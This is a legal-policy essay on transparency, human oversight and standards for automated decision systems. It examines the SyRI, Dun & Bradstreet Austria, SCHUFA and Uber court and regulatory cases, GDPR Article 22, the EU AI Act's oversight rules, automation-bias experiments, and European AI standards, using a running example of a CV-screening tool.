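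The challenge to Northpointe's score failed and the challenge to SAS's survived, although the two companies kept much the same things secret. One reason is that the score mattered more in Houston. Houston also argued that its score was only one factor, but the court disagreed because of the 15% target and a policy that listed low scores as a ground for not renewing contracts. The inputs also differed. Loomis could check his own criminal record, whereas a teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' students across Texas.

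### SyRI: a model withheld from the judges

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked government records from up to 17 categories, such as employment, housing and tax. A risk model assigned points for indicators, with more points for more improbable ones. A total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. Analysts reviewed the hits, and those they thought worth investigating became risk reports, which authorities could keep for two years.

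Several civil-society groups challenged the legislation behind SyRI. The government would not reveal the model, the indicators or the data it used in any particular project. It refused to show the model even to the court, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a "simple decision tree", but the judges could not verify this.

Notice was also weak. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them. But the government had no duty to tell them that it had analysed their data or filed a report.

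The legal test came from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires a fair balance between an intrusion and its purpose. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently pressing purpose, but held that the legislation failed the test because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The volume of data and the lack of independent review before each project also counted against the legislation.

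The groups argued that SyRI was discriminatory because the government had used it only in what it called problem districts. The court found a risk that the model would make links based on low income or an immigrant background, and no way to tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. This is quite a low bar for a claimant, who would otherwise have had to prove bias in a model that nobody outside the government could examine.

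The court ruled that the SyRI provisions were not binding on the groups that won the case or the people whose interests they represent. It declined to order the government to disclose the models, noting that an administrative court could hear such a request. It also suggested that a secret model might be acceptable if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation has to contain

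A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy. When the data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic, D&B appealed and invoked trade secrecy.

An Austrian federal court found against D&B in 2019. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, thought the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The information also showed clear signs of being wrong, because the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit.

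An expert for the Vienna court listed what D&B should provide, including the mathematical formula, CK's data, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

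The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. D&B would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the list of scores would. The balancing must be done case by case and can't end with the person receiving no information. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

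The judgment settled how to interpret the GDPR, but the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B must do for CK.

### Rulings that followed

In November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden considered how much detail an explanation must give, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. A lender had rejected a loan application from a woman with a score of 85.96%. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that general information about scoring was not enough and that Schufa had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind her score. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, adds that the data protection authority had to act against Schufa but could choose how.

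In 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice considered when the right applies. On 21 October it set aside the rulings in four Schufa cases and sent them back to Dresden for rehearing (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the decisive point is whether a company relied heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that Schufa does not have to provide more information for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

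In a similar dispute in Austria, a company argued on appeal to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's highest administrative court, that Article 15(1)(h) covers only a particular automated decision, and that having contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time" can't be enough. The court drew on a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about Schufa's scores when it addressed this point in June 2026.

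If an explanation is owed only when the decision depended heavily on the score, the woman with the CV could face a serious obstacle, because she may first have to show that her score decided the outcome. Uber and Ola drivers faced the same difficulty in Amsterdam.

### Can anyone contest a decision without the algorithm?

Loomis argued that he could not verify his score without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors, and the Houston teachers' expert called EVAAS scores a "black box" that nobody could challenge. The same argument underlies both complaints: people need reasons to contest a decision, those reasons require knowledge of the model's internals, and disclosure would provide that knowledge.

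People usually need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. A person can sometimes manage without them, for instance by pointing out a wrong arrest record or offering fresh evidence of ability, but she has to guess what matters. A rejected applicant might spend her whole appeal defending her exam results when the tool had deducted points for her career break. The Court of Justice justified the right to an explanation on the same ground, that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it.

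She could learn what to contest without seeing the model's internals. The CV tool took off ten points for a break longer than a year, so the supermarket could tell her that with a shorter break she would have scored 74 and passed the cut-off of 70. This would reveal only one fact about the software firm's model.

Counterfactuals have weaknesses. Several are usually true, and the company chooses which to give. Suppose a management certificate would have added eight points. The supermarket could truthfully say that she would have scored 72 and passed with the certificate, without mentioning the break. A court applying *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could reject that answer because it doesn't disclose which of her data the tool used, but only if the court knew about the break. A counterfactual about one woman also doesn't show how women fare in general. And if the software has a bug, a counterfactual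 from the same software may be wrong too.

Checking a score does require more than a reason, because someone has to confirm that the company used the right data and applied its method correctly. The internals matter for that, so the argument for disclosure is strongest here, but it depends on who receives the material. CK would have gained little from a formula. In Houston the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. This suggests that code is of limited use without the data, since each score depended on everyone else's. It doesn't prove that full disclosure would have failed, because SAS was still withholding equations and decision rules.

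Confidential expert review can cover much of this. A data protection authority can demand the model and the data, and its staff have a legal duty of secrecy. An expert could run the applicant's CV through the version of the tool that scored her, see whether it gives 64, and compare the supermarket's explanation with what the tool did. But the applicant would have to trust a check she could not see. The expert might also miss something she would notice, such as a period of part-time work that the tool had counted as a break.

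The argument therefore justifies giving the person affected a truthful reason and giving someone independent of the company enough access to check it, but not giving everyone the algorithm. Houston's teachers and the people in SyRI's files had neither the reason nor the independent check. The courts in those cases saw no need to force disclosure of the trade secrets, because they could stop or restrict the use of the systems instead. The Texas court said that if a public agency relies on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

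### What proves a breach

Nearly all the evidence in these cases was written, and none of the courts had to run the software. The Hague court worked largely from the text of the legislation, which neither required that people be notified nor described the model. In Houston, the most damaging evidence was the district's written answers, its internal targets and a "frequently asked questions" document explaining why it would not recalculate a score. The Wiesbaden court compared Schufa's reply with what Article 15 requires.

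This makes a transparency breach easier to prove than unfairness, which usually requires results for whole groups of people. An adjudicator mainly needs the notice, the person's request, the reply and any contract or policy that shows how much the score counted. A missing notice or an empty reply can be a breach even if the score was correct, so proving the breach does not show that the decision was wrong.

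Testing the model becomes relevant when someone complains that an explanation is false. Even then, documents may reveal the problem first, as they did for CK, whose good score was inconsistent with the phone company's refusal. The CV applicant could begin with her rejection email and the supermarket's reply to her request. If the reply mentions only her lack of a certificate and she suspects she was denied an interview because of her career break, somebody will have to run the version of the tool that scored her, assuming the software firm still has it.

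## Human oversight: what counts as a human decision

Suppose the supermarket tells the woman who scored 64 that the software did not reject her, because a recruiter looked at her application before she was rejected. Whether this review matters depends on what the recruiter's job was.

The recruiter may have made the decision herself, reading the CV, treating the score as one piece of information and remaining free to invite the applicant despite a low score. She may only have had the power to override the software, which put everyone scoring below 70 on a rejection list and sent the emails at six o'clock to anyone she hadn't removed. Or she may have monitored the tool, checking its pass rates once a month with the power to switch it off, and never seen this application.

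A company can truthfully call any of these arrangements human oversight. Monitoring can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of women, which a recruiter reading one CV at a time would probably miss, but the software still decides each woman's application. The power to override is harder to classify, because the recruiter takes part in the decision only if she considers the application before the email goes out.

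### What Articles 22 and 14 require

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it has more than a symbolic role, according to European guidance summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

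Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

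| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A decision about a person | The design of a high-risk system |
| Who must comply | Whoever is responsible for the decision, often the deployer | The provider |
| What proves a breach | A decision with serious effects in which no human took a meaningful part | A design that prevents people from overseeing the system effectively |
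| Most useful evidence | Records of who did what in that case | The interface, the instructions and tests with users |

The supermarket could therefore buy a tool with an excellent override function and still breach Article 22 if nobody uses the override. A recruiter might also decide every case herself but have no way to interpret the tool's scores, which would be a problem for the provider under Article 14.

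As an exception, Article 22 lets an organisation automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A recruiter's review of a rejection after the applicant complains is therefore a safeguard, and doesn't show that a human made the original decision.

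The findings so far rest on Article 22, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to PPC Land (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to change Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

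It is harder to say who made a decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as with Schufa and the lenders that use its credit scores. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from Schufa. When she asked Schufa about it, the company told her her score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

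The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice answered yes in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that Schufa's calculation was automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so that it plays a determining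 role.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally wouldn't know how Schufa had calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right.

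The Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores and did not investigate the practice itself, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Later claimants still have to show how heavily a particular company relied on a particular score, as in the four Schufa cases that went back to Dresden. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

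The supermarket relies on the CV tool at least as heavily as the banks relied on Schufa, since it rejects everyone who scores below 70. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the software firm's scoring could itself be the decision. That argument is weaker if the firm only runs the tool on the supermarket's instructions, because Schufa produced scores on its own account. The charity that uses the scores to decide which CVs to read first has a stronger case that its decisions are human, especially if it can show that some people with low scores got interviews.

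### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. When drivers in an Amsterdam case complained about automated dismissals, Uber answered that its employees had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team then decided whether to end the contract. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to consider facts beyond the software's warning.

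According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found "meaningful human intervention" because two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver's account. EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, so the court did not have to test whether the reviews had happened as Uber described.

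On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that Uber had not shown that the risk team's work in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

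The fourth driver lost. No one disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

An interview is useful evidence of a human decision because it leaves a record and can give the reviewer information that the software didn't have. It is still only indirect evidence, because an employee can interview a driver with no intention of changing the outcome, and a careful reviewer might find the truth in trip records without speaking to anybody. But Uber could have produced case notes or examples of overturned warnings for the other three drivers. The court was right to give little weight to a written protocol alone, since it showed only what employees were supposed to do.

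On the same day, the court decided two related cases about drivers' requests for information on Uber's matching and pricing systems and on software at Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how rides were allocated. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the requests across the three cases, but limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. Eight months later, the SCHUFA ruling covered some of those situations by treating an influential score as a decision in its own right.

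In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to give two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the information that the Court of Appeal had ordered in the deactivation ruling. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

### The €824,990,000 fine

Uber's largest penalty over automated decisions came from the Dutch data protection authority. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and opened its investigation in April 2021, according to A&L Goodbody's *290m fine imposed on Uber by Dutch data protection watchdog*. Before this penalty, the case had led to fines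 of €10 million over information for drivers and €290 million over data transfers to the United States.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a further fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had tracked drivers' behaviour and customer reviews, and the authority found that it deactivated accounts in these situations:

- If the software suspected fraud, it deactivated the account temporarily. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of unnecessary detours and of accepting trips without intending to complete them.
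- If customer ratings were too low, it also deactivated the account temporarily.
- If ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently.

The Dutch authority considered all of these to be automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The effects were significant because a driver with a blocked account could not take rides or earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms both breaches and says that Uber has since stopped them.

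Uber has appealed the decision. It said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber also said that it uses human reviews and lets drivers appeal. Paganini notes in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026) that the question for Uber's appeal is whether those protections existed at the time.

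Uber and the authority disagree most clearly about permanent deactivation. Uber told Sterling that it had never automated such decisions, while the authority found that software had sometimes made them when a driver's ratings were low. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by software alone, which would suggest that it once did. The paraphrase may be loose, though, and internal records would be much better evidence.

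Uber reportedly defends its suspensions for suspected fraud by saying that they were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. In this defence, Uber doesn't dispute that software alone imposed the temporary suspensions. The appeal court may therefore have to decide whether losing a few hours' or days' income affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It probably does if the driver relies on Uber to pay the rent.

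Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not said how many drivers the automated suspensions affected in total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%.

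Sterling saw the decision, dated 17 August, but the authority had not published it in full when Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) appeared. The public summaries state that no human took part but do not describe the logs, internal documents or testimony the authority relied on. As of the European Data Protection Board's summary in October 2026, no court had made a final ruling on the fine.

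Drivers are also seeking compensation. PersonalData.io, a group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a separate foundation's court summons, goes further, alleging that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. If a court accepted this claim, adding a human reviewer would be a much less practical remedy, because Uber makes such decisions for every trip.

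### A reviewer with eight seconds per case

The fine concerned decisions that nobody reviewed, and in the Amsterdam case Uber could show very little about its reviewers. A case with a real reviewer and good records is harder to judge. Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket checks 10,000 rejections that the CV tool proposes. She spends eight seconds on each and overturns 20, so she agrees with the tool 99.8% of the time.

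This looks like rubber-stamping, but a very accurate tool could produce the same figure. The share she overturns depends on three things:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of proposed rejections that are wrong, c is the share of those errors she catches, and w is the share of correct rejections she overturns. A rejection counts as wrong if a competent recruiter with enough time would have invited the applicant. If all 20 of her overrides were right, w is zero, and the same record could come from very different reviewers.

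| Wrong rejections among the 10,000 | Errors she catches | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 500 | 20 | 4% |

To tell them apart, an adjudicator needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. The supermarket could give a random sample of the rejected CVs to experienced recruiters who have plenty of time and can't see the scores. If these recruiters would also have rejected nearly everyone, the high agreement is easy to explain. If they would have invited one applicant in 20, the original recruiter missed most of the tool's errors.

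The supermarket could also add strong CVs with falsely low scores to her queue and count how many she catches. Even a test with 20 of these planted errors can be informative, because a reviewer who catches more than about 14% of such errors would miss all 20 less than one time in 20. But the planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, since a brilliant CV with a score of 3 is much easier to spot than a good one with a 64.

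### Do reviewers catch errors?

Recent experiments suggest that people often follow bad recommendations, so high agreement with a tool is weak evidence that it is accurate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

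In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Relying on a recruiter as the main protection against a biased tool is therefore risky.

Training doesn't guarantee protection either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations and averaged 84.9%. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half, who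 averaged 73.3%. The sample was small and the doctors evidently resisted some of the errors, but a training certificate would have been poor evidence that they could catch them all.

These experiments measured people doing artificial tasks. An experienced recruiter may do better with a tool she knows well, or worse after 9,000 CVs, when mistakes are rare and she has stopped expecting them. The results are a good reason to test the supermarket's own reviewer, but they can't show how she handled a particular application.

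### What logs, authority and training can prove

Time logs are most useful at the extremes. Eight seconds is enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a driving licence the job requires, but not to read a two-page CV and consider whether six years at home with children should count against them. If the recruiter had to make that kind of judgement, the log is strong evidence against the supermarket.

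An average can mislead, however. The recruiter would also average eight seconds if she spent two seconds on each of 9,900 applications and about ten minutes on each of the other 100. In that case, she would have made a real decision about the 100 and almost certainly not about the rest. The Amsterdam court made the same kind of distinction when it treated the driver whom Uber had interviewed differently from the other three. Because Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, the woman who scored 64 needs the log for her own application, though even a long entry would prove only that her CV was open on a screen.

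Authority is easier to document, but a reviewer may have it only on paper. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance that said reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The recruiter's job description may give her that authority while her manager expects 450 reviews an hour, or one every eight seconds, and requires a written justification only when she disagrees with the tool. Her 20 overrides support the supermarket's claim that she had real authority, provided that those applicants got their interviews. An adjudicator should also ask what happened to recruiters who overrode the tool more often.

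Training records show whether the recruiter knew what the score measured and when the tool tends to fail. Missing records matter most, because a recruiter who doesn't know that the tool deducts ten points for a long career break can hardly correct for it.

An adjudicator who knows only the eight seconds and the 99.8% should demand an explanation from the supermarket but not find a breach. If the supermarket can then show that the recruiter saw the CV, had time for the difficult ones and catches planted errors, the high agreement probably means the tool is good. If its only evidence is a policy that a human reviews every case, it should lose, because it is in much the same position as Uber was in Amsterdam.

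Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions even when they are correct. Proof that the tool is right 99.8% of the time would therefore not exempt the supermarket, because it does not show that a human made the decision. The supermarket would need one of the exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would have to provide the safeguards that exception requires.

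## Standards bodies: certificates and presumed compliance

The software firm may answer the woman who scored 64 by saying that the CV tool meets the European standard. Under EU law this can carry real weight if the standard is a harmonised one, meaning a technical standard that a recognised European body has written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. But the firm could easily overstate this answer, because a harmonised standard has legal effect only for the requirements it covers, and the only one so far for the AI Act covers very little of her complaint.

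### How a European standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, much EU product law has stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, and the AI Act does the same. The European Commission described each step a standard goes through in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. EN 18286, a quality management standard, is the first to complete them all for the Act.

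In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards institutes, for AI standards, and in 2025 it revised the request to match the final Act. Experts appointed by the national institutes draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work to explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not vote or draft.

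A finished draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the national institutes collect comments and vote. For EN 18286 this ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft did not get the approval it needed, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Under fast-track measures from October 2025, a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the final vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). EN 18286 had no positive enquiry, so it went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the iTeh standards catalogue. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

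The Commission must assess an adopted standard before it can have any effect under the Act. For AI, it uses its own staff, although it can hire consultants. They use a checklist to assess whether the text is consistent with EU law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that others can reproduce. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied it to all the AI drafts and found several problems, including with the level of technical detail.

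If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citing a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise. An authority that doubts the product must show what is wrong with it. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that ignores them has to prove compliance in another way, which is often expensive, as Johansen points out in *When the technical meets the political*.

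### What EN 18286 covers

The standard supports one article of the AI Act, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* identifies as Article 17. That article requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures and responsibilities. It lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

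The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 treats "quality" as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. It has clauses on staff competence, suppliers and changes to a system. It also has an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", which means that following it is optional.

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system itself. Article 10 covers data and bias, Article 13 transparency towards deployers, and Article 14 human oversight. The European Commission has also requested harmonised standards for these articles, but Napolitano reported in December 2026 that the other standards were still in development. Providers therefore cannot yet rely on the presumption for fairness, transparency or oversight.

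CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard may provide these indirectly, because a firm that has to plan its tests, record the results and follow up complaints is more likely to notice that its tool penalises career breaks. But the firm could have all the right procedures and still sell a tool that passes far fewer women than men.

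### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

The firm might instead show the supermarket a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An outside auditor examines how the organisation sets its AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The certificate covers the organisation, or the part of it named in the certificate's scope. The auditor may look at records about the CV tool but doesn't certify the tool itself, so a brochure that calls it "ISO 42001 certified" is wrong.

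ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. This should make certificates from different certifiers easier to compare, but it does not add a test of the product.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purposes of the two management systems. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If the CV tool wrongly rejects women who rarely complain, the risk to the firm's objectives may be small while the harm is serious. But ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so a certified firm will have done some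 of the relevant work. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches that standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### The draft standard on bias

The standard that matters most to the rejected applicant is prEN 18283, a draft on managing bias. It opened for comment in October 2026, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft edition from November. It has no legal effect yet, and the text may change. According to DIN's summary, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

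Providers would choose their own metrics and fix their tolerances before testing. Napolitano adds that they must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Fixing the tolerances in advance is sensible, because a firm that has already seen an eight-point gap can easily justify a ten-point tolerance. The groups, the tolerances and the reasons for each metric go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

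The tests start from the position that a system is unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. This can make a big difference in a small sample. Suppose the software firm chooses equal opportunity and tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points. In its test, the tool selects 300 of 400 qualified men (75%) and 219 of 300 qualified women (73%). The gap is two points with a standard error of about 3.4, so an ordinary significance test finds nothing wrong. One way for the firm to show that the gap is within its tolerance would be to calculate a 95% upper limit:

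upper limit = gap + 1.645 × standard error = 2 + 1.645 × 3.4 ≈ 7.5 points

The upper limit is above five, so the firm has not shown that the tool is acceptable. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 and the upper limit to 3.7, and the tool would pass. Because the firm has the burden of proof, a small sample counts against it, unlike in an ordinary significance test, where a small sample protects the firm.

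The choice of metric can still decide the result, as it did for tool A, which met equal opportunity but failed the four-fifths rule. The draft may not satisfy the Commission's checklist on this point. A metric with a written justification is hardly arbitrary, but two providers could justify different metrics and reach opposite conclusions about identical tools.

The draft also requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. The firm could therefore test its scores thoroughly without learning whom the supermarket interviewed.

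### Who checks the system

Before anyone sells or uses a system, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. The software firm will carry out this assessment for the CV tool.

The Act distinguishes AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. AI in a product generally goes through the product's existing checks. Annex III lists the stand-alone purposes, which include hiring, credit, education and welfare. Providers of nearly all Annex III systems assess their own compliance under Article 43, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July amendments. The provider checks its quality management against Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that its design process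 and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The provider of a hiring tool, by contrast, assesses itself whether or not it has applied the standards.

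According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment, at least for an initial period, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety and the risks of these AI uses were different. The limit was reasonable in 2024, when few people could have said what an inspector of hiring tools should measure. The argument for it weakens as standards appear, because inspectors can then check systems against them.

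For now, the applicant can't expect an independent certificate to exist. She might find a declaration by the company whose tool rejected her, but the duty to make one has been postponed until December 2027 for hiring tools. The amending law on EUR-Lex links the postponement to the late standards.

### From "meets the standard" to "respects the principle"

Suppose the Commission eventually cites the bias standard in its present form, and the software firm declares that the CV tool meets it. The conclusion that the tool treated the applicant fairly would depend on four premises:

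1. The tool meets the standard.
2. A tool that meets the standard meets the Act's requirements on bias.
3. A tool that meets those requirements is fair.
4. A tool that was fair in the firm's tests is also fair in the supermarket's use.

The firm supplies the evidence that the tool meets the standard. That evidence may be good, and an authority can ask for the bias profile and check it. Until someone does, the declaration mainly shows that the firm was willing to sign a claim of compliance.

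The presumption of conformity supports the step from meeting the standard to complying with the Act, which is the strongest part of the argument. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it. If the bias profile considered sex but the tests left out everyone with a career break, that omission would be a good place to start a rebuttal.

The inference from compliance with the Act to fairness is much weaker. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures. But discrimination law still determines whether the supermarket can justify penalising career breaks, and a presumption of compliance with the Act need not settle that question.

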